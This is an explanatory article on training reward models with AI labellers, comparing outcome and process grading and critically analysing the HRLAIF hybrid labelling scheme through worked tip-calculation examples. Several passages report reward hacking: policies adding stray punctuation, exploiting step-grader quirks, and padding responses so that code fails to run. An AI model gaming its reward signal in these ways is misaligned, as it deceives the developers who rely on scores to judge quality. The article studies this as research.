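# Grading the Reasoning Behind AI Answers to Train Reward Models

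## Reward models, AI labellers and written-out reasoning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a question and an answer and returns one number, higher for better answers. Developers of large language models use these scores to train their systems because nobody can write down a general formula for a good answer. The reward model learns from comparisons in which a person, or nowadays more often another language model, marks the better of two answers to the same question. Choosing the better poem or summary is a matter of judgement, but the final answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong, and the working that leads to it can be right or wrong separately. A grader that checks both has to decide how to judge a response when only one of them is right.

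### Working on the page

Language models do better on many problems if they write out their working first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called this working a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that leads to the final answer. They gave each model eight worked examples. This alone more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

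*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, includes a problem of this kind. A customer pays $25 for a haircut and leaves a 15% tip; what is the total? A chain of thought might be "15% of 25 is 3.75, and 25 plus 3.75 is 28.75", followed by the final answer, $28.75. The chain of thought and the final answer together make up one response.

A grader can assess only the reasoning that a model writes out. Wei and colleagues left open how closely a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer.

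### From comparisons to scores

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which is better. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into a single score.

The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every response has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Write $s_w$ for the score of the preferred response and $s_l$ for the score of the other:

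$$P(w \text{ beats } l) = \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible, which amounts to making this quantity small on average over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a 2 and the other a 1. The gap is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the gap would be $-1$, $\sigma(-1)$ would be about 0.27, and the loss would be about 1.31. Training would then apply a correction to the gap roughly 2.7 times as large.

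Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a score of 2 means that a response is better than one scored 1 on the same prompt, not that it is good. The loss sums only over labelled pairs, so two responses that nobody compares add no term to it.

### From scores to a trained model

The language model that the developers actually want to improve is called the policy. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google, give the objective in a common form:

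$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta)\, r(x, y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})\big]$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from the model it started as, and $\beta$ (0.05 in their experiments) sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy can learn to write text that scores highly but reads badly, which is known as reward hacking. Even with the penalty, Lee and colleagues found that their trained policies often added stray full stops and spaces to the ends of summaries, possibly because of reward hacking. They removed these extra symbols before showing the summaries to people.

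In their set-up, the policy receives a single reward after the last word of the response and zero before that. This reward can teach the policy to reason carefully only if the labellers considered the reasoning when they compared responses for the reward model's training data.

### Who does the comparing

At first, people supplied the preference labels. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and it has to be redone whenever the developers change their minds about what they want. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the human labels for one quality, harmlessness, with labels from a language model, which in this role is called an AI labeller. They showed the model a prompt and two responses and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which response better fitted a written principle. The answers became preference pairs, and training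 went on as before. They used about ten short principles in place of the tens of thousands of human labels they would otherwise have needed, and named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Lee and colleagues tested how well AI labels can replace human ones. Their AI labeller first wrote out its reasoning about two candidate responses. The researchers then fed that reasoning back in and recorded the probabilities the labeller assigned to "1" and "2" as the better response. Because labellers tend to favour a position, they ran each pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results. The smallest model they tried picked the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%. On summarisation, human judges preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the untrained starting point 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels.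 When judges compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each equally often.

Lower cost also drove the move to AI labels. Lee and colleagues put an AI label at about $0.06 and a human one at $0.67, at 2023 prices and excluding the cost of training annotators. Li and colleagues paid ¥0.32 for an AI to label all nine responses to a prompt, compared with ¥6.3 for three human annotators to label a single pair. The gap has since widened. In *Lecture 7* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert estimates that AI feedback costs less than one cent per prompt and a piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more. He describes AI feedback as the eventual default.

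AI labelling has not fully replaced human labelling. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert cites a rule of thumb to explain why: human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. A reward model can average out noise given enough pairs, but it will learn a bias that runs through all the labels.

Li and colleagues found one such bias on problems that have a right answer. Their labeller gave higher marks to detailed, well laid out responses, whether or not they were correct. To address this, they checked the final answer first and then compared the reasoning, a scheme they call hybrid labelling.

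### Judging the answer and judging the steps

Those two checks correspond to an older distinction between outcome supervision, which grades a response by its final answer alone, and process supervision, which grades the steps. If there is a reference answer, meaning a known correct final answer, a few lines of code can often grade the outcome. A response has outcome correctness if its final answer matches the reference answer. Process correctness is a separate property, which a response has if the steps leading to its answer are valid, though "valid" needs a more careful definition than it first seems to.

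*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of feedback on a model's reasoning steps with feedback on its final answer alone. It appeared in November 2022, a month before Bai and colleagues introduced AI feedback, and relied on human annotators to mark the first serious mistake in each solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, followed in May 2023 and was far larger, with 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Each label marked a step as positive, negative or neutral.

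Both teams used the labels to train process reward models, which score every step. An AI labeller can also read two whole responses, decide which has better reasoning, and record the result as an ordinary preference pair. A reward model trained on these pairs still gives each response a single score.

Besides taking labour, grading steps can make the reward easier to exploit. A step grader is usually a trained model with blind spots, whereas a program that compares a number with the reference answer has no learned preferences for the policy to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on step-level rewards, warns that a policy trained directly against a step grader can learn to exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise argues that learned step graders bring back a weakness that checking outcomes by program had removed.

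### Four responses to one haircut

The haircut problem is small enough to show what each kind of grading detects. Response A below uses the arithmetic from the Tencent example, and the other three responses are invented.

| Response | Working | Final answer | Answer right? | Steps right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% of 25 is 3.75; 25 + 3.75 = 28.75 | $28.75 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 15% of 25 is 4.25; 25 + 4.25 = 28.75 | $28.75 | Yes | No, both wrong |
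| C | 15% of 25 is 3.75; 25 + 3.75 = 28.25 | $28.25 | No | First right, second wrong |
| D | 25 + 15 = 40 | $40 | No | No, takes 15% for $15 |

B makes the tip 50 cents too high and then adds up 50 cents too low, so the errors cancel. D's mistake is in what the 15 stands for. Its one sum is correct, so a checker that only verified equations would pass it.

The four responses form six pairs, and outcome grading ranks four of them, with A and B each beating C and D. It can't rank A against B, since both end in $28.75, or C against D, since both end in wrong answers. The total Bradley–Terry loss over the four ranked pairs stays the same if A and B swap scores, or if C and D do. More outcome labels on this problem therefore can't train the reward model to prefer the sound response to the lucky one, or the near miss to the muddled one.

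Cases like B do occur. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from one of their models and found two that were right by coincidence. Uesato and colleagues measured the same thing as trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one bad step. A policy trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong and one trained to imitate human worked solutions got 22.3% wrong, but their trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%. These trace errors are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed, but the policy trained on final answers had the higher rate whether a fault counted only when both raters saw one (7.9% against 4.8%) or when either did (31.7% against 18.0%). These are old models, and today's make fewer mistakes on grade-school maths. Even so, Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, still describe correct answers with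 flawed or self-contradictory steps as not uncommon.

One reason B matters, even though the customer gets the right total, is that its errors won't cancel out on the next bill. Lightman and colleagues provide some further evidence from small reward models trained on identical solutions with different labels. The solutions were labelled step by step by a large process reward model, as a whole by that same model, or by checking only the final answer. Each small model then picked the best of up to 500 solutions to a problem. Step labels worked best and final-answer checks worst. The researchers attribute the gap between the two whole-solution labels to cases like B, which the final-answer check marks as correct. The test counted only final answers, so labels that told A from B helped even by the outcome standard. However, it tested only the choice among finished solutions, and no policy was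 trained on the scores.

A reward model trained on outcome labels can sometimes distinguish A from B, even though the labels themselves do not. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the predictions of their outcome-trained reward models agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels used to train them. They add that this may be specific to their dataset.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 responses with wrong answers, all of which would get the same mark if graded by outcome. In 46%, much as in C, the reasoning was right except for a minor flaw such as a calculator error or a missing step. In the other 54%, as in D, the reasoning showed a misunderstanding of the problem or became incoherent.

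A is clearly the best of the four, and a teacher who gives partial credit would put C above D. Ranking B against C is harder. B has the right answer, but it makes two mistakes where C makes one, and a student who wrote C plainly understands tips better. Li and colleagues put B above C because they let the answer decide. They use the reasoning to put A above B, and they don't rank C against D.

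## The scheme that checks the answer first and the steps second

Li and colleagues adopted this order of checking after a simpler method gave disappointing results. In work published in March 2024, they tried to improve a Chinese and English chatbot using AI preference labels from gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI then sold to developers. They first asked it for one overall judgement of each pair of responses, which they call basic labelling. In human comparisons, the policy trained on those labels had a win ratio of 58.13% against the starting model (50% would mean the two were equal). But evaluators found only 58.33% of its responses satisfactory, down from 62.92% before training.

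The win ratio and satisfaction can move in opposite directions. Evaluators compared two responses side by side for the win ratio, but for satisfaction they judged each response alone and passed it only if it was honest, harmless and helpful. If training improves some acceptable responses but makes others unacceptable, the policy can win more comparisons while failing the satisfaction test more often.

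The haircut problem was one of the test cases. The starting model gave only the total, $28.75. The trained policy gave the same total and added that the tip was $3.75 because 25 × 0.15 = 3.75. Both responses were satisfactory, and evaluators preferred the longer one. Another test case was a request for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The trained policy supplied much more of the poem and a long commentary, and evaluators rejected the response because the commentary was inaccurate.

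After reviewing cases like these, Li and colleagues concluded that the wins came mostly from better presentation of responses that were already good enough. The policy's responses had become more detailed, but they also contained more faulty reasoning and invented facts, which Li and colleagues attributed to the labels.

### What the labeller rewarded

Basic labelling was careful for its time. Li and colleagues took the prompt from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT as a judge of two chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Swapping the order of the answers changed ChatGPT's verdict on 66 of the 80. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write an explanation before giving scores, sampled several such judgements, and averaged over both orders. Together these steps raised its agreement with the majority view of three human annotators from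 44.4% to 58.7%. The annotators themselves agreed with that majority 71.7% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues kept the written explanation and the averaging over both orders. Such precautions are still needed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order flipped 24% of verdicts for the most consistent of four judges and 53% for the least consistent. Averaging can offset a preference for one position but not a preference for length or polish, because a response is just as long and polished in either position.

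The labeller had to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each response and give it a single overall score from 1 to 10. The prompt did not put accuracy ahead of detail. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) later measured how AI judges weigh such qualities. They had four judges, one of them a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, score chatbots on five separate qualities and then overall. The style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness. They also altered one chatbot's responses and had GPT-4o mini judge the results. Changing one important fact in every response lowered the chatbot's score by 13%, while compressing the responses lowered it by 63% and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

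Judges of mathematics have a similar weakness to the one seen with those open-ended chat prompts, even though a wrong total in a sum ought to weigh more than one wrong fact in an essay. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave open models two solutions to a maths problem and asked which, if any, were correct. When exactly one was correct, the better judges got up to about 80% of cases right. But when the correct solution came from the weaker of the two models being judged, accuracy often fell below 20%, which is worse than choosing between the two at random. Simple features of the wording, such as sequences of parts of speech, were enough to predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts. That is partly justified, since stronger models write differently and are also right more often, but the accuracy below 20% is harder to justify.

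Li and colleagues (2024) could draw on an earlier study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). Zheng and colleagues took 23 responses containing numbered lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 in only two. But in 20 gradings of maths answers, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, so the answers it was grading had misled it. Having it reason step by step before judging cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

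Li and colleagues offer two explanations for their own labeller's failures. The first is that it lacked the right answer to some questions. The second is that it had to solve the problem, check both responses against its solution and score them in one go, which was too much for gpt-3.5-turbo to do reliably. Giving the labeller a reference answer addresses the first problem, and splitting up the work addresses the second.

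### Check, sort, then compare

The scheme has three stages. First, the labeller checks the final answer of every response to a prompt, using the reference answer as an aid. Second, responses with the right final answer go into the correct set and the others go into the wrong set, and every response in the correct set ranks above every response in the wrong set. This sorting needs no judgement. Third, the labeller compares the reasoning of the responses within the correct set.

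For a pair of responses $y_i$ and $y_j$, with $R_c$ for the correct set, $R_w$ for the wrong set and $L$ for the labeller's score, the resulting label is

$$\ell(y_i, y_j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \in R_c \text{ and } y_j \in R_w \\ 1 & \text{if } y_i, y_j \in R_c \text{ and } L(y_i) > L(y_j) \\ 0 & \text{if } y_i, y_j \in R_w \end{cases}$$

A label of 1 means that $y_i$ wins. Li and colleagues call 0 an equal label, but they say that a pair labeled 0 produces no loss when they train the reward model.

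For the haircut problem, sorting by answer puts A and B in the correct set and C and D in the wrong set. This ranks the same four pairs as outcome grading. Comparing the reasoning in A and B then adds a fifth pair, with A above B, while C and D stay unranked against each other. Reasoning can change a response's rank within the correct set but can't move it from one set to the other.

Li and colleagues leave the wrong answers unranked because they doubt that their labeller could rank them sensibly, and they call this the conservative choice. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, also sort answers by correctness first and reasoning second, but they rank the wrong answers too.

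Li and colleagues call the method "hybrid" because the labelling goes through different phases for different categories of prompt. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, mistakenly describes it as a mixture of AI and human feedback. An AI does all of the comparing, and people contribute only the reference answers. Most open datasets already include these answers, and for private data Li and colleagues suggest having people write them in advance.

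The quality of those reference answers probably matters a lot. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that AI judges do badly on questions they cannot answer themselves, and they recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. With better references, a small judge such as Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with machine-written references. This is encouraging for at least the first stage of a scheme built around a weak labeller. A reference answer helps less in the third stage, where both responses already reach the correct answer and the labeller has to find any mistake in the steps.

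The scheme also needs a reference answer, which limits where it applies. Li and colleagues used it for mathematics and multiple-choice questions and kept basic labelling for the other tasks, including summaries and reading comprehension. They suggest extending the scheme to coding by having an AI write tests for the program, sorting the responses by whether they pass, and comparing the explanations.

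### The instructions

For multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues separated the stages. The labeller saw one response at a time and had to report only which option that response chose, if any. A plain text comparison then checked that letter against the correct one. This is much easier than judging the answer, because the labeller doesn't need to know which option is correct. If a response argues for option C, the labeller should report "C" however eloquent the argument is.

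Once the sets were formed, the labeller compared the correct responses using a prompt much like the basic one, except that it also had to assess whether the reasoning behind the chosen option was relevant and true. This check is useful because a blind guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues instead combined all the stages into a single prompt containing the question, the reference answer and two responses. The labeller first compares each final result with the reference answer and gives each response a base score from 1 to 10. Then it checks the working for errors and subtracts 3 points if it finds any. It writes out its reasoning before giving each response a final score.

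The table shows how this might go for the haircut problem. The base scores are invented, since the prompt leaves them to the labeller.

| Response | Final answer | Base score | Deduction for errors | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $28.75 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | $28.75 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| C | $28.25 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | $40 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The prompt does what the scheme requires for A and B, but the grading is coarse because the prompt deducts 3 points no matter how many errors there are. A right answer with one error in its steps and a right answer with five would both score 7.

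The scores for the wrong answers are harder to explain. D's score falls below the bottom of the 1-to-10 scale. More importantly, C and D have different scores, although the scheme requires them to be equal. A labeller could easily give C the higher base score, since $28.25 is only 50 cents off. Li and colleagues do not explain how the scores for two wrong answers become "equal". They may have treated every score below a cut-off as wrong, or they may have checked the final numbers separately and thrown the scores away.

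The same gap affects pairs with one right answer. Suppose the labeller gave C a base score of 8 for coming so close, then overlooked the slip in its addition. C would finish on 8 and B on 7, so the wrong answer would win. The formula prevents this only if something other than the two scores records which answers are right, and the output format in the prompt has no place for that. Comparing the numerical answers by program, as was done with the option letters, would have been a simple fix.

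### Were the labels any better?

Hybrid labelling cost only slightly more than basic labelling, averaging ¥0.35 per prompt for nine responses instead of ¥0.32. Over the 18,500 prompts in the main training set, the difference is at most about ¥555. The ¥0.35 covers the calls to gpt-3.5-turbo but not the writing of reference answers for datasets that lack them. Li and colleagues estimate that human labelling would cost about ¥150 per prompt. This looks like an arithmetic slip, since nine responses form 36 pairs, which would cost about ¥227 at their own price of ¥6.3 per pair. Either figure is more than 400 times the cost of the AI labels.

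To measure quality, they drew 500 pairs from each main category and had people check the labels.

| Category | Basic labelling | Hybrid labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.13% | 82.21% |
| Mathematics | 55.55% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.05% | 78.05% |
| Others (reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries) | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| All | 58.60% | 68.35% |

On multiple-choice questions, basic labelling did slightly worse than chance. From those pairs, the reward model learned a lot about gpt-3.5-turbo's preferences but almost nothing about which response was better. The improvement in the top two rows is the most direct evidence that the scheme works.

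The basic and hybrid columns describe different sets of pairs because Li and colleagues counted only labels that declared a winner. Basic labelling usually picks a winner between two wrong answers, so the pair counts and the labeller can be marked down for it. Hybrid labelling calls the same pair a tie, which excludes it. The hybrid column therefore leaves out a kind of pair that Li and colleagues consider especially hard.

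This probably accounts for only part of the gain. If basic labelling did no better than a coin toss on pairs of wrong answers, dropping those pairs would raise its accuracy on the rest. But for that to raise accuracy from 55.55% to 80.0% in mathematics, about four fifths of the pairs would have to be pairs of wrong answers. For multiple choice, no proportion of such pairs would explain the gain, because basic labelling was below 50% before they were dropped.

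A more serious gap is that the table doesn't separate easy labels from hard ones. The reference answer almost decides the label when one answer in a pair is right and the other is wrong. When both are right, the labeller has to judge the reasoning, which is the new part of the scheme. The 80.0% for mathematics combines both kinds of pair. If three fifths of the counted pairs had one right and one wrong answer, and the labeller got all of those correct, it would need only 50% on the rest to reach 80.0%. So the published figure is compatible with a labeller that grades the reasoning of right answers no better than chance, and also with one that grades it well. Li and colleagues give no breakdown that would show which is the case.

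### From better labels to a better policy

Li and colleagues trained one reward model on the basic labels and another on the hybrid labels. Both started from the same 13-billion-parameter chatbot, which the team had built on Meta's Llama 2. They had collected nine responses to each prompt: one from the chatbot, four from similar models, and four from others such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. So gpt-3.5-turbo was sometimes grading responses from GPT-4, a considerably more capable model.

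A fifth of the data was held back for testing. The reward model trained on the basic labels agreed with its held-back labels 85.03% of the time, and the one trained on the hybrid labels 85.72%. The difference is not evidence that the hybrid method is better, because each model was predicting the labels of its own labelling method. People had agreed with the basic labels only 58.60% of the time, yet a reward model could still predict them with 85% accuracy. The labeller's preferences were consistent enough to learn, even where they had little to do with which response was better.

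Both policies then earned steadily higher rewards during reinforcement learning. With the hybrid reward model, rewards rose more slowly for mathematics and multiple-choice questions than for other categories. Li and colleagues guess that this reward model was better at checking correctness, which made it harder for the policy to gain reward on these questions by improving its presentation.

The researchers tested the policies every 120 training steps on four benchmarks: C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), MMLU (exam questions in English), GSM8K (math word problems), and HumanEval (which runs the code a model writes). The starting model averaged 47.26. After 360 steps, the policy trained on basic labels had dropped to 39.42, while the hybrid one was at 47.31.

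Most of the nearly eight-point gap may reflect a formatting problem on one benchmark, HumanEval, rather than a large loss of ability. In an appendix, Li and colleagues report that the basic policy's HumanEval score fell almost to zero. The benchmark asks for code with no explanation, but the policy kept wrapping its code in friendly descriptions, so the result would not run. The policy had scored 30.48 on HumanEval at its best checkpoint. A fall from there to zero would lower the four-benchmark average by 7.6 points, nearly all of the 7.84-point drop. This is a reconstruction, because Li and colleagues don't say at which step the score came close to zero.

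The drop is still a real fault, because the policy gave explanations when instructed not to, as one would expect after training on labels that favour detail. But this is different from forgetting how to program. When people judged the coding responses in ordinary use, they found 45% satisfactory both before and after training, whichever labels Li and colleagues had used.

The hybrid policy kept its HumanEval score until about step 480, even though Li and colleagues had not changed the coding labels. They suggest that better labels in some categories keep the policy stable in general. This may be because a single reward model scores every category. If the labels stop favoring detailed answers in mathematics and multiple choice, the model may learn a weaker preference for detail in the other categories too.

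More accurate mathematics labels did not improve the policy's performance in mathematics. The policy trained on basic labels improved a little on GSM8K during training, while the one trained on hybrid labels did not, even though people had agreed with the hybrid mathematics labels 24 points more often. Li and colleagues conclude that more accurate labels may protect existing abilities without adding to them.

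### The extra safety data

The two policies differed in more than the labels for mathematics and multiple choice, because HRLAIF also has a component for harmful requests. Li and colleagues gave the starting model 14,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, used GPT-4 to pick out the harmful responses, and had the starting model rewrite each one to be harmless. People who checked a sample found that GPT-4 judged harmfulness correctly roughly 88% of the time. The rewriting produced 1,000 additional preference pairs, each ranking a rewritten response above the harmful original, and only the hybrid group trained on them.

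To separate the two components, Li and colleagues trained a third policy with the hybrid labels for mathematics and multiple choice but without the safety pairs. They compared each policy's best benchmark average at any checkpoint and its lowest rate of toxic output on the ToxiGen test.

| Training | Best benchmark average | GSM8K | HumanEval | Lowest toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic labels | 47.05 | 56.55 | 30.48 | 0.61% |
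| Hybrid labels and safety pairs | 47.51 | 56.25 | 31.70 | 0.31% |
| Hybrid labels only | 47.80 | 57.24 | 31.70 | 0.61% |

The safety pairs halved the lowest toxicity and seem to have reduced helpfulness slightly. They can't be the reason the hybrid policy did better on the benchmarks, since the policy without them did even better.

At their best checkpoints, though, all three policies score within a point of one another and of the starting model's 47.26. The difference on HumanEval between 30.48 and 31.70 is two of its 164 problems. Li and colleagues also chose these checkpoints using the same scores they report, which inflates the results in every row. Stopping early with basic labels would have lost very little, but also gained little, because the policy had hardly changed by then. The large difference between labelling methods appeared in the middle of training.

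### Five prompts out of 240

Benchmarks miss much of what users care about, so Li and colleagues hired an outside team of about 20 annotators. Three annotators voted on each response without knowing which model had written it. The test set had 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories. The published percentages all correspond to 20 prompts per category, and they are easier to interpret as counts.

| Category (20 prompts each) | Satisfactory before training | After basic labels | After HRLAIF |
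|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Safety | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coding | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Open questions | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Knowledge | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Writing | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Summaries | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Rewriting | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Classification | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Extraction | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| All 240 | 151 (62.92%) | 140 (58.33%) | 156 (65.00%) |

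The overall improvement of 2.08 percentage points over the starting model amounts to five prompts. Three come from multiple choice and two from safety, and gains and losses cancel out across the other ten categories. In mathematics, the second category to get the new labels, each of the three models satisfied the annotators on 5 of 20 prompts.

A difference of five prompts is too small to show that HRLAIF improved on the starting model. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about ten prompts. The 16-prompt gap between HRLAIF and basic labelling is stronger evidence, though still not overwhelming by the same measure. The real margin of error is probably smaller because all the models answered the same prompts, but calculating it would require knowing how many prompts changed from satisfactory to unsatisfactory or back, which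 Li and colleagues don't report. They also report only one training run with each kind of label, so the comparison can't show how much results vary between runs.

The category counts support the idea that bad labels for one kind of task can hurt performance on another. With basic labelling, the policy lost 12 satisfactory responses across summaries, rewriting, classification, extraction and reasoning. With HRLAIF, it lost only 4 in the same categories, even though HRLAIF had no new labelling method for any of them. The counts are so small that the pattern is suggestive at best, but it agrees with what happened on HumanEval.

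HRLAIF had a win ratio of 56.87% against the starting model, compared with 58.13% for basic labelling. Basic labelling also did better in the comparisons on open questions (85% against 77.5%) and writing (65% against 50%). However, it produced fewer satisfactory responses than HRLAIF, which a developer who chose between the methods on preferences alone would have missed.

### Longer training, and what nobody tested

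Both policies got worse when trained for too long. Annotators also judged the basic policy early and late in training. Its satisfactory responses fell from 150 early on to 140 in the middle and 131 late, and its win ratio had dropped to 54.37% by the late stage. Annotators judged HRLAIF only at the middle checkpoint, but its benchmark scores also fell as training continued, while the reward kept rising.

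Li and colleagues attribute this to the policy overfitting to the reward model. They explain that an AI labeller can't check every detail of a response, so a reward model trained on its labels can't either, and invented details may remain after training or even become more common. They expected that using GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, for all the labelling would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Hybrid labelling delayed the decline, but a developer would still have to decide when to stop training.

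The experiments also leave open which part of the scheme was responsible for the results. The move from basic to hybrid labelling introduced four changes at once: reference answers, a strict rule that correct answers rank above wrong ones, a closer look at the reasoning behind correct answers, and the decision to leave wrong answers unranked. The run without safety pairs keeps all four, so it can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues did not do two further runs that would have separated them. One would stop after sorting the answers and leave the correct set unranked, to show whether grading the reasoning adds anything. The other would let the labeller rank the wrong set as well, to isolate the effect of leaving it unranked.

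My guess would be that the reference answers did most of it, but that would be a guess about gpt-3.5-turbo in particular.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as that model's shutdown date, so anyone running the missing experiments now would probably have to use a different labeller, with different weaknesses.

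## What makes written reasoning correct

A labeller that marks responses down for errors in their reasoning needs a rule for what counts as an error. Any sensible rule distinguishes Response A from Response B. It is harder to judge a response that makes a mistake and then retracts it, or one that guesses an answer and then shows that it fits.

### Valid steps and correct prefixes

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what comes before it. Most wrong steps have both faults, but some have only one. A fifth haircut response, E, gives 15% of 25 as 4.25, then adds 25 + 4.25 = 29.25. The addition follows from the line before it, but the total is false. In B's second step, the total of $28.75 is true but does not follow from 25 and 4.25.

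A grader can treat E's addition in two ways. Taken alone, with the earlier line as given, it is valid, and a teacher who never penalises the same mistake twice would tick it. As part of the whole text so far it fails, because that text already contains an error. Researchers call the question plus everything up to a given step a prefix. Write $v_t = 1$ if step $t$ follows from everything before it, and $v_t = 0$ if it does not. The correctness of the prefix ending at step $t$ is then

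$$c_t = \min(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_t)$$

A single invalid step, the "weakest link" in the paper's title, sets $c_t$ to 0 for that step and every later one. A response with $T$ steps has process correctness if $c_T = 1$.

Jia and colleagues label prefixes because later steps inherit an earlier error, which makes it unclear what it would mean for one of them to be right. Until the first error, each step builds on true statements. A step that follows from true statements has a true conclusion, so the grader only has to check whether each step follows. But the labels carry little information, because they depend only on where the first error occurs. A ten-step solution has 11 possible label patterns, compared with 1,024 if the grader judged each step separately. A solution with a single slip in its second line gets the same labels as one that keeps going wrong from that line on.

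Many process reward models learn from labels that measure whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step, rather than whether the step is correct. To label a step automatically, researchers have a language model continue from it several times and check how often the continuations reach the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. A strong model that continues B after "15% of 25 is 4.25" may notice the error, correct it and reach $28.75, so the wrong step gets a good label. A weak model may get the addition wrong after A's correct first step, so that step gets a bad label. The version of this method that Xie and colleagues started from labeled a step correct if at least one of eight continuations reached the right answer.

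### Seven hard cases

The table applies the two definitions to cases that graders actually meet.

| Case | Are the steps valid one by one? | Is the whole text correct? | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that cancel (B) | No | No | Nothing, B fails either way |
| An error the model later corrects | One is not | No, read literally | Whether withdrawn steps count |
| A missing step | Depends on the gap | Depends on the gap | How much a reader should fill in |
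| A lucky guess | No | No | What to do with a bare answer |
| A guess checked by substitution | The check is | Only if the check settles the question | Whether guessing is a fair method |
| A valid but unusual method | Yes | Yes | Whether the intended method matters |
| True but irrelevant padding | Yes | Yes | Whether to mark down irrelevance |

Corrected errors cause the most trouble in practice, because current models often backtrack. Suppose a response reads "15% of 25 is 4.25. No, 3.75", and then finishes like A. Under the formula above, everything after the slip counts as wrong, even the correct total. Jia and colleagues avoid this by limiting their definition to reasoning without self-correction. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro look for flaws in solutions with right answers,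 and told it not to count errors that are corrected later in the solution.

A sensible rule would be to grade only the steps that the final answer still depends on. This requires an explicit retraction of any mistake. Mang and colleagues' instructions include an example of a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get $x = -827$, and on the next line writes $x = 73$, which happens to be correct. Nothing in the text explains the change, so there is no correction to credit.

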